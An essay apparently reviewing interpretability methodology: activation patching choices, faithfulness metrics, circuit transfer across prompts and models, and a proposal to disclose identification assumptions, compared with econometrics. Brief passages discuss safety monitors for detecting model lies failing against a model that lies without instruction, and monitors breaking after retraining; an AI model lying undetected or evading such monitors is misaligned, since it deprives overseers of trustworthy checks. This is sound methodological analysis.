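Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise to the key tokens and swapping them for similar tokens. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise produced a clear peak in the importance of the MLPs around layer 16, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of where the model processes facts. With swapped tokens, the peak was barely visible. Across different versions of the test, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped tokens.

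The choice also changed which heads they detected in the IOI circuit. Using probability as the metric, they detected one of the three Name Mover Heads and neither of the two main Duplicate Token Heads when they swapped tokens, but no Name Mover Heads and one Duplicate Token Head when they added noise. Noise also made another head that detects duplicates look harmful, although it normally helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism by pushing the network into states it does not normally reach, and they recommend swapping tokens. However, noise does not always exaggerate, since token swaps gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks.

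They also prefer the logit difference to probability because probability can hide components that work against the right answer. If the right answer has a probability of 1% in the corrupted run, restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most one percentage point, whereas the logit difference can keep falling.

#### Granularity and prompt template

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of how much such choices matter. Miller and colleagues identified six choices in any ablation experiment, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made the same six choices.

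They then rescored the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87%, but other combinations of choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means that the right name leads by a wider margin in the circuit's output than in the full model's. Ablating connections instead of whole heads, at the positions specified by the circuit, gave a median well above 100%, even though this version matched the original hypothesis most closely. The score was also higher for templates that put the subject's name first.

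The order of averaging and dividing also affected the scores. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first, then dividing the circuit's average by the model's, gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the IOI prompts, calculating the percentages first gave substantially higher scores.

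Some of this disagreement is not evidence against the circuit. Miller and colleagues give an example using a small compiled network that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's value with its value from another input therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zero removes the position information, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under the second test. Three search algorithms had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three could recover it perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit with the same kind of ablation that the algorithms used.

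A specification curve for a network can therefore mix choices that change the estimand with choices that should not affect the result. Replacing activations with zeros tests how GPT-2 comes to output a name at all, as well as which name, while replacing them with averages over similar sentences tests only which name. Averaging the scores from these two methods would be meaningless, but a large gap between them may be informative. The IOI circuit's faithfulness also rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the average activations. That number has nothing to do with what the circuit is supposed to explain, so a result that depends on it is fragile.

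#### Intervention strength

Asiaee varied both the strength of the intervention and the metric. Each test ran a network and a simplified version of it on one input, swapped some internal values for those from another input, and compared the two outputs. The probability of swapping each value was 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. One metric checked only whether the predictions matched, and the other two measured the distance between the outputs.

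At probabilities up to 0.2, fidelity was between 0.94 and 0.99, and the choice of metric made no detectable difference. At 0.5, fidelity fell to 0.674 when measured by matching predictions and to 0.578 when measured by one of the distances, and the two confidence sequences no longer overlapped. Researchers could therefore call the same explanation almost perfect or poor, depending on whether they reported only mild or only severe swaps.

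Severe swaps can also erase differences between explanations. When Asiaee compressed a layer of an image network from 512 units to 128, a method that merged units scored 0.956 under mild swaps and one that kept the most variable units scored 0.917. Under severe swaps, they scored 0.483 and 0.493, too close to distinguish with the test. Swapping half the values produces a mixture of two images that the network would never encounter, so it is unclear how much a low score under severe swaps should count against an explanation. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several strengths so that readers can judge an explanation for their intended use.

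### Transportability and local effects

Varying the analysis shows how stable a result is in its original setting. External validity is a separate question of whether the result holds elsewhere, such as on other prompts, later in training or in another model.

Joshi and colleagues point to the theory of transportability, which covers when a researcher can use an experiment in one population to calculate an effect in another. Suppose that a training programme raises the incomes of people under 30 by $3,000 and of older people by $1,000. In a city where half the participants are under 30, the average effect is $2,000. In a city where only 20% are, it should be

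0.2 × $3,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $1,400

This calculation assumes that the effect within each age group is the same in both cities. That assumption would be false if the second city had none of the jobs the programme prepares people for.

The same calculation works for prompts. If a patch restores 80% of the gap when the subject's name comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 60% on a balanced test set and 44% on text where the subject comes first only 10% of the time. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so the calculation is safe as long as the new prompts of each type resemble the tested ones. It is not safe for another model, where the two effects themselves may differ. A researcher who has the other model can repeat the experiment. Transportability matters when they can't, for example when they apply findings from an open model to a closed one, or to a checkpoint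 (a saved stage of training) that does not exist yet. They then have to say which parts of the mechanism they assume are the same.

Economists also distinguish the effect on everyone from the local average treatment effect, which is the average effect on people whose behaviour an instrument changed. Suppose a lottery allocates training places, and 60% of winners enrol, while 20% of losers find places elsewhere. If winning never discourages anyone from enrolling, 40% of people enrol only if they win. If winners earn $800 more than losers on average, and winning affects income only through enrolment, the average effect of training on that 40% is $800/0.4, or $2,000. We can't use the lottery to estimate the effect on people who would have enrolled anyway or on those who would never enrol.

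Patching needs no such correction, since every patched run receives the new value. But researchers can narrow the population in other ways. They usually look for circuits only in tasks that a model performs well, because a circuit for a missing ability would mean little. If they also discard the prompts that the model gets wrong, the resulting circuit describes only the model's successes, and a developer who wants to understand the model's failures would need a separate study.

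### Circuits on new prompts

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits carry over between versions of the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants, using GPT-2 small and Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 7 billion parameters respectively. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

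| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (136 pairs) | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding means keeping track of which object is where. For example, a prompt lists what is in several boxes, and the model has to name the object in one of them. In the Qwen model, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer worsened steadily as the positions moved further apart.

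Only 32% of the pairs transferred in both directions, but 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeded when each direction is counted separately. A failure can also be a small shortfall that the test was sensitive enough to detect. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that a transfer may work in only one direction because the mechanism for a harder variant includes the one for an easier variant. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are therefore the strongest evidence for different mechanisms. By contrast, sequence completion always transferred, which agrees with the earlier finding that copying circuits with different edges were largely interchangeable.

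High faithfulness on varied prompts does not guarantee that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in the Llama model using equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts, and the search merged two mechanisms into one list of edges. The mixed circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as that of the circuits found on each task alone. Those separate circuits scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's tasks. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 70% in only one and 2% in neither.

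To address this, Rai and colleagues group prompts by which edges seem to matter for each, then look for a circuit in each group. Economists do something similar when they estimate a programme's effect separately for different kinds of people. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about the mechanisms, which still need testing.

### Later checkpoints and larger models

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models on 300 billion tokens. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over its role, and the model's performance on IOI held steady.

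The algorithm changed much less than the heads. Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit at the end of training and measured how much each of its three steps contributed at earlier checkpoints and in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Most scores were above 50%, the heads that write the answer scored above 70%, and the scores did not shift suddenly once the circuit had formed. Some details differed between models. For example, the 160-million-parameter model, unlike the larger ones, did not use Duplicate Token Heads.

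A claim such as "the model finds the repeated name and suppresses it" is therefore more likely to stay true after further training than a claim about a particular head. A monitor built around head 6 in layer 4 could stop working a few checkpoints later. But Tigges and colleagues looked for an algorithm they already knew, and with a score of 50%, other mechanisms may also contribute. They studied simple tasks in one family of models that share an architecture and training data, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

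More recent evidence across model families is mixed. In the study of sign errors in long calculations, the location of the error carried over from a Llama model to Phi-4, but the edit that corrected it did not. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, 19 of 51 pairs of entity-binding variants transferred in both directions in the Llama model and 9 of 50 in the Qwen model, so how well circuits generalise across prompts also depends on the model.

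### One model or transformers in general

This variation between models does not weaken a claim about a single model, such as how a company's deployed model recognises a harmful request. However, the researcher has to repeat the work if the company retrains the model.

A claim about transformers in general needs evidence from a sample of transformers. Suppose a researcher picks five at random from some population and finds the same algorithm in all of them. If a share q of the population lacked the algorithm, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)⁵, which stays above 5% until q reaches about 45%. The result is therefore compatible with nearly half the population lacking the algorithm. To bring this upper limit on q down to 5%, the researcher would have to find the algorithm in all of 59 randomly chosen models. Five sizes of Pythia provide even less evidence than five random models, because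 a feature they share may come from their common training data.

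## Whether papers should have to state identification assumptions

Researchers who extend a finding to other prompts or models rely on assumptions, and readers can judge those assumptions only if they know what they are. Economists increasingly expect anyone who reports a causal effect to explain why the data reveal that effect and not something else. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues for a similar rule in interpretability research.

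### How the expectation arose in economics

In the early 1980s, many economists distrusted their own field's statistical work. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, compared the applied econometrician to a farmer who notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost, and credits the bird droppings. A second farmer credits the shade, and the same data fit both explanations. Leamer also complained that economists fitted perhaps thousands of models and published the ones they liked, so that "hardly anyone takes anyone else's data analyses seriously".

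Leamer split the variance of an estimate into two parts:

total uncertainty = S + M

S is sampling uncertainty, which shrinks as the sample grows. M is uncertainty about bias, such as bias from an omitted variable, and a larger sample does not reduce it. The data contain no information about the size of M, so the researcher has to judge it on other grounds. Suppose a roomful of volunteers measure the width of a coin with rulers. Recruiting three more rooms of volunteers would halve the standard error, but using a micrometer would improve the measurement more.

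Leamer's remedy was for researchers to report the whole relationship between their assumptions and their conclusions, which Leamer summed up as "The mapping is the message." In a regression on murder rates in 44 American states in 1950, each additional execution appeared to deter thirteen murders, with a standard error of seven. Leamer then considered which control variables people with different outlooks, such as a "right winger" or a "bleeding heart", would be willing to drop, and recalculated the estimate for each. In some of the resulting models, executions appeared to increase murders.

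LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, exposed the bias directly by comparing the results of a randomised trial of an employment and training programme with the estimates an econometrician might have produced without the trial. Many of the standard methods failed to reproduce the trial's result. Economists seldom have a trial to compare against, but interpretability researchers can make this kind of comparison routinely. Méloux and colleagues, for example, checked a fast approximation to patching against exact patching and found that the approximation tended to give lower averages.

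Over the next two decades, many economists turned to randomised trials and natural experiments. In 2010, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke called this change the "credibility revolution". Researchers who worked this way were expected to name an identification strategy: where the variation in treatment came from (such as a lottery for training places) and what assumptions they needed to infer the treatment's effect from it.

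The norm has spread unevenly across economics. *Causal Claims in Economics* (2025) estimates that the average share of a paper's claims backed by causal methods rose from 7.7% in 1990 to 31.7% in 2020. In *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2024) searched about 24,700 working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research for phrases such as "identification strategy". The share of papers with such a phrase levelled off at around 40% after 2016. It was about 50% in applied microeconomics, which includes research on labour, health and education, and some 15 percentage points lower in finance and macroeconomics. Some of the other papers are pure theory, to which the norm doesn't apply. Even so, the norm is strongest in applied microeconomics, and using such a phrase is much easier than listing one's assumptions.

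Critics object that the norm favours questions that happen to have a clean research design. Heckman and Pinto (2023) warn in *Econometric Causality* that economists who rely only on such methods stop considering important policy questions. A lottery for training places can show whether training raises the winners' incomes, but not what would happen if a government trained a million people and the pay for their new skills fell, because that would change the losers' wages too.

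A similar rule could push interpretability researchers towards tasks like IOI, which has one-word answers and easily matched prompts, and away from questions such as how a model plans a long argument. But a reader who commented on Gelman's *When thinking about causal inference, mechanistic or process models are important* (2025) makes a modest case for the economists' norm. Researchers can still run a bad natural experiment, but if a study could never have separated cause from association, it is harder for them to publish it without admitting this.

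### Lin and Liu's proposal

Lin and Liu do not ask interpretability researchers to use instruments, natural experiments or any particular causal framework. They want to import only the habit of disclosure, and propose five requirements for authors:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the identification strategy that supports it.
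3. Include a numbered section of identification assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could refute it, a sensitivity analysis, or a description of a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

They would add these to the checklists that authors complete when they submit papers to machine learning conferences.

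Those who want papers to state their identification assumptions use the slogan "Validation is not identification." A validation metric, such as faithfulness or interchange intervention accuracy, measures how well an explanation did in an experiment. Identification assumptions are the conditions under which that result favours the explanation over its rivals. The distinction is sound, because alignment maps have reached perfect accuracy on untrained networks, and a patch can change the output through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

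Lin and Liu use one word for both effect identification and mechanism identifiability, so they ask for too much in some cases. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the circuit includes every causal pathway, patching does not activate dormant pathways, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. A researcher needs all three to call a head part of *the* mechanism, but none of them to report that patching it raises the logit difference by 2.6 on a given set of prompts.

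Lin and Liu also argue that a causal claim "has no meaning" unless the researcher states the conditions for identifying it from data. Heckman and Pinto (2021), in an earlier paper also called *Econometric Causality*, separate three tasks: defining a causal quantity with a model, working out whether ideal data would reveal it, and estimating it from real data. A claim has meaning once the first task is done. For example, Pearl's question about how patients would fare on a drug if they took only their usual amount of aspirin is clear, even though no trial can answer it without further assumptions.

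Economists state assumptions such as the exclusion restriction largely because their data cannot confirm them. But a researcher with access to a network's weights can test many of the conditions on Lin and Liu's lists, and should then report the test result instead of stating an assumption.

In the proposal's own worked example, Wang and colleagues would have had to assume that the IOI circuit is complete, meaning that it includes every pathway the model uses for the task. They had already tested something close to this, and their circuit failed when they searched for the worst set of heads to remove. Listing completeness as an assumption would have made their paper less accurate.

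### What the audits show

Lin and Liu support the proposal with two audits. In the first, one person read ten papers, chosen by hand to cover four kinds of method. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Five used a validation metric to support causal claims without separating it from identification, and three more did so with caveats.

In the second, two people independently coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a validation metric for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. Under the stricter rule, those papers included all six on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction, but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that the literature on patching illusions has made researchers in that area more careful.

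The result of zero out of 30 is almost worthless as evidence. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as year. An abstract cannot contain a section of the paper, so they would have found none even if all 30 papers had one. One author later recoded 20 of the papers with the same result, but again used only abstracts. This limitation probably inflates the other count too. Coders marked a paper if it offered a validation metric as causal support without separately stating its assumptions, and few abstracts have room to state them. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the second audit covers only what is visible in an abstract, but still call the absence of dedicated sections a robust finding.

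Agreement between the coders was also low on the most important question, whether a paper discloses its assumptions. They gave the same answer for 57% of papers. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders' kappa was 0.26, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When another person recoded the papers, the new labels matched the settled ones with a kappa of only 0.08. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as further evidence that authors do not state their assumptions clearly. It could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear, or that the abstracts gave the coders too little information.

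The first audit avoids the problem with abstracts but depends on one person's reading, and Lin and Liu describe several things in the papers incorrectly. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, but the circuit has 26 and the search covered all 144. They also say that paper had no test that could have refuted its claims, but Wang and colleagues ran the completeness test and also checked their prediction that mentioning "Mary" a second time would cause the model to make mistakes.

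Lin and Liu also fault Wang and colleagues for not addressing the concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised, but that critique appeared about a year later. It also concerned learned directions inside a component, whereas the IOI study patched whole heads. Lin and Liu say that Makelov and colleagues assumed the patched subspace was the only source of the effect, when the point of that paper was that this assumption is unsafe. And they describe *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential 2023 study of sparse autoencoders, as a study of GPT-2, but the paper used a one-layer transformer that its researchers had trained themselves.

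It is still plausible that none of the ten papers has a section dedicated to identification assumptions, since interpretability has no such convention. But neither audit included any economics papers for comparison. A numbered list of these assumptions may be uncommon in economics too, where only around 40% of working papers even use the phrases that Goldsmith-Pinkham searched for.

Joshi and colleagues collected better evidence about wording. They took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the rung of Pearl's ladder that each method reaches with the rung that the wording suggests. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence, depending on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Joshi and colleagues call these gaps "potential" because the words may be mere convention. Some gaps may also be smaller than they appear, because the study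 treats patching as evidence about interventions only, although it can also answer counterfactual questions. The study and the audits make a reasonable case that causal wording in this field is often ambiguous, but they do not show how often authors fail to discuss their assumptions.

### Objections to a disclosure rule

Some researchers regard interpretability as engineering and care more about whether a method works than about what it proves. Lin and Liu answer that the rule would apply only to papers that use causal language, which others can avoid. That makes the rule easy to evade. A developer who reads that a component is "associated with" deception may well remove it to try to reduce deception, which makes sense only if the link is causal.

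Engineers cannot avoid causal claims altogether, since "adding this direction raises the refusal rate" is one. But a claim like that needs a clear estimand and a suitable sample of prompts, and hardly any identification assumptions, so a sensible rule would require little of papers that make it.

Others think the field is too young for standard requirements. Lin and Liu reply that they are asking authors only to state assumptions that their experiments already need. But which assumptions are needed depends on the claim as well as the method. For sparse autoencoders, Lin and Liu list the assumption that latents do not divide into simpler parts. A researcher needs this assumption to claim that a "blue square" latent is a basic unit of the network, but not to claim that ablating the latent changes a model's answer. A single template for each method would treat both claims alike.

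A third worry is that authors would fill the new section with stock phrases. Lin and Liu accept this risk and want reviewers to tell substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones, but they also offer templates for authors to copy, which would make the problem worse. Leamer described how assumptions turn into habits, with economists comfortable assuming normally distributed errors mainly because most other economists did. He admitted to having half-believed that it was a fact. Pre-registration in economics also gives some reason for caution, since it seems to help only when it includes a detailed plan. Lin and Liu's fourth requirement may therefore be the most useful, because authors must state a finding that would count against their particular claim, which is hard to copy from a template.

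*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a rival norm that relies more on measurement. Authors would report how their result compares with a null such as a randomised network, how uncertain the result is, how much error remains in the best explanation, and which alternatives they have not ruled out. They would not have to use the paper's formal notation, but they should be able to say, if asked, which queries their explanation is meant to answer and which explanations they considered. Exploratory work would be exempt.

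This norm is harder to satisfy with stock phrases, because a comparison with 20 random networks produces a number that others can check. But it doesn't remove the need to state assumptions, because such a comparison cannot show whether a direction labelled "honesty" represents honesty, or whether a circuit found with templates also operates on ordinary text.

### Whether success on a task is enough

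A more radical objection is that researchers should judge their methods by results instead of trying to establish mechanisms. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for this in 2025, calling it pragmatic interpretability. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, a team picks an ultimate goal, then a proxy task on which success would be progress towards that goal. The team judges its work by behaviour on the task rather than by internal measures such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations. This responds to a real problem, since sparse autoencoders can score well on such measures even when trained on random networks.

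Interpretability research has also had practical successes that didn't require proof that the concepts or directions it found were the only correct ones. Joshi and colleagues mention concepts extracted from a chess-playing network that improved grandmasters' play, and directions that make a language model refuse requests.

They reply to the pragmatists that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would still fail at the real goal. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of lies in a set of conversations where researchers have instructed a model to lie. It may have learned to detect lying, or only the kind of instruction the researchers used. Either would explain the 95%, but a monitor that detects the instruction would be useless against a model that lied without one. Joshi and colleagues point to similar failures in practice. Edits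 to a model's stored facts can revert when someone rephrases the question, and probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed on data that differed from their training data.

They call this an identifiability requirement, but it is weaker than requiring a unique explanation. If the team could test its monitor on a representative sample of the lies it will have to detect, the success rate alone would be good evidence that the monitor works. Two rival accounts of how it works might both fit the results, but the team wouldn't need to choose between them to use it this way. Doctors likewise prescribe drugs that have done well in trials without knowing exactly how they work.

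The requirement matters most when nobody can sample the real cases, perhaps because they are rare or because the model that will produce them doesn't exist yet. The argument from proxy to goal then depends on an assumption about what the two have in common, which a pragmatic paper should state. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which shares much of the pragmatists' outlook, adds that a test of usefulness without a null and a measure of uncertainty can produce false discoveries, as other tests can.

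### Natural experiments or structural models

Economists have long been divided between two traditions, though Lin and Liu write as if econometrics had only one to borrow from. In the design-based tradition, which the credibility revolution made dominant in applied microeconomics, researchers look for close-to-random variation and use it to measure an effect, without having to explain how the effect comes about. In the structural tradition, researchers write equations for how people make choices and how those choices lead to outcomes, and use the equations to predict the results of untried policies.

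Heckman and Pinto defend the structural tradition, which they trace to the Norwegian economists Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo. They treat causality as a thought experiment in which one input to an equation changes while the others stay fixed. One of their examples is

Y = βT + U

where T is the treatment and U stands for every other influence on the outcome Y. If T and U are unrelated, an ordinary regression of Y on T recovers β. If they share a cause, the regression is biased, but the effect of T for a fixed value of U is still β. If T itself changes U, the regression also picks up the part of T's effect that goes through U.

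The same equation can describe an attention head. Let T be what the head writes, and suppose later heads respond to it, so that U = γT + e, where e covers everything the head does not influence. If the later heads are free to respond, changing T by one unit changes the output by β + γ. If β = 1 and γ = −0.95, the total effect is only 0.05, because the later heads compensate for nearly all of the change. This is roughly how the backup heads in GPT-2 small make up for the loss of the Name Mover Heads. An ablation measures only the sum of β and γ. A structural account requires each value separately, and can then predict that the head will have a large effect if someone disables the later heads.

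The statistician Andrew Gelman reached a similar view, though he learned causal inference in 1985 from Donald Rubin, who emphasised that a randomised experiment can measure an effect without any account of the mechanism. Gelman now thinks that such an effect is rarely useful alone. Most effects are too small to measure precisely without a model, researchers usually want to generalise beyond their sample, and effects vary from case to case. Even when an effect is clear, people want to know how it works. A pharmacologist's model of how a drug moves between parts of the body is also causal, since it predicts what will happen if the concentration in one part rises, although statisticians and economists tend to reserve the word "causal" for designs that treat the process as a black box.

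Interpretability looks more like this second kind of work. A researcher who has found that a head matters usually then asks what it computes and which other components use the result. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* observes, a standard causal study often targets one quantity, such as an average effect, whereas an explanation of a network should answer many different queries. Much of circuit analysis also consists of mediation problems, and Heckman and Pinto's 2021 paper argues that potential outcomes notation works well for randomised trials but hinders work on mediation, because it leaves out the equations that connect the variables.

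The structural model also carries risks, because economists have to choose the form of their equations before they can estimate them, and a wrong choice can bias the answer in ways the data do not reveal. Leamer's complaint and LaLonde's comparison both concerned results that depended heavily on modelling assumptions. An interpretability researcher who starts with an algorithm and then trains a map to find it in a network faces the same danger if the map is too flexible. The measured effect of a patch does not depend on the proposed algorithm, so it still holds for those prompts and that edit even if the researcher later abandons the algorithm.

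The comparison with economics is imperfect. A structural economist tries to discover unknown equations, but an interpretability researcher already has the network's equations, in its weights, and wants a simpler set that behaves the same way. The risk that many other simple sets would also fit is therefore greater than the risk that some hidden influence has been missed. Anyone with the weights can also run a new intervention at once, whereas an economist may have to wait years for a government to try the policy whose effects the model was built to predict, and the government may never try it.

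This suggests that what a paper should disclose depends on what it claims. Design-based habits are enough for a paper that claims only the effect of a patch, which mainly needs to specify the edit, the comparison, the prompts and the metric. A paper that claims a mechanism should also set out its simplified account, say which interventions the account is meant to cover, and report at least one prediction about a case not used to build it, as Wang and colleagues did with the second mention of "Mary".
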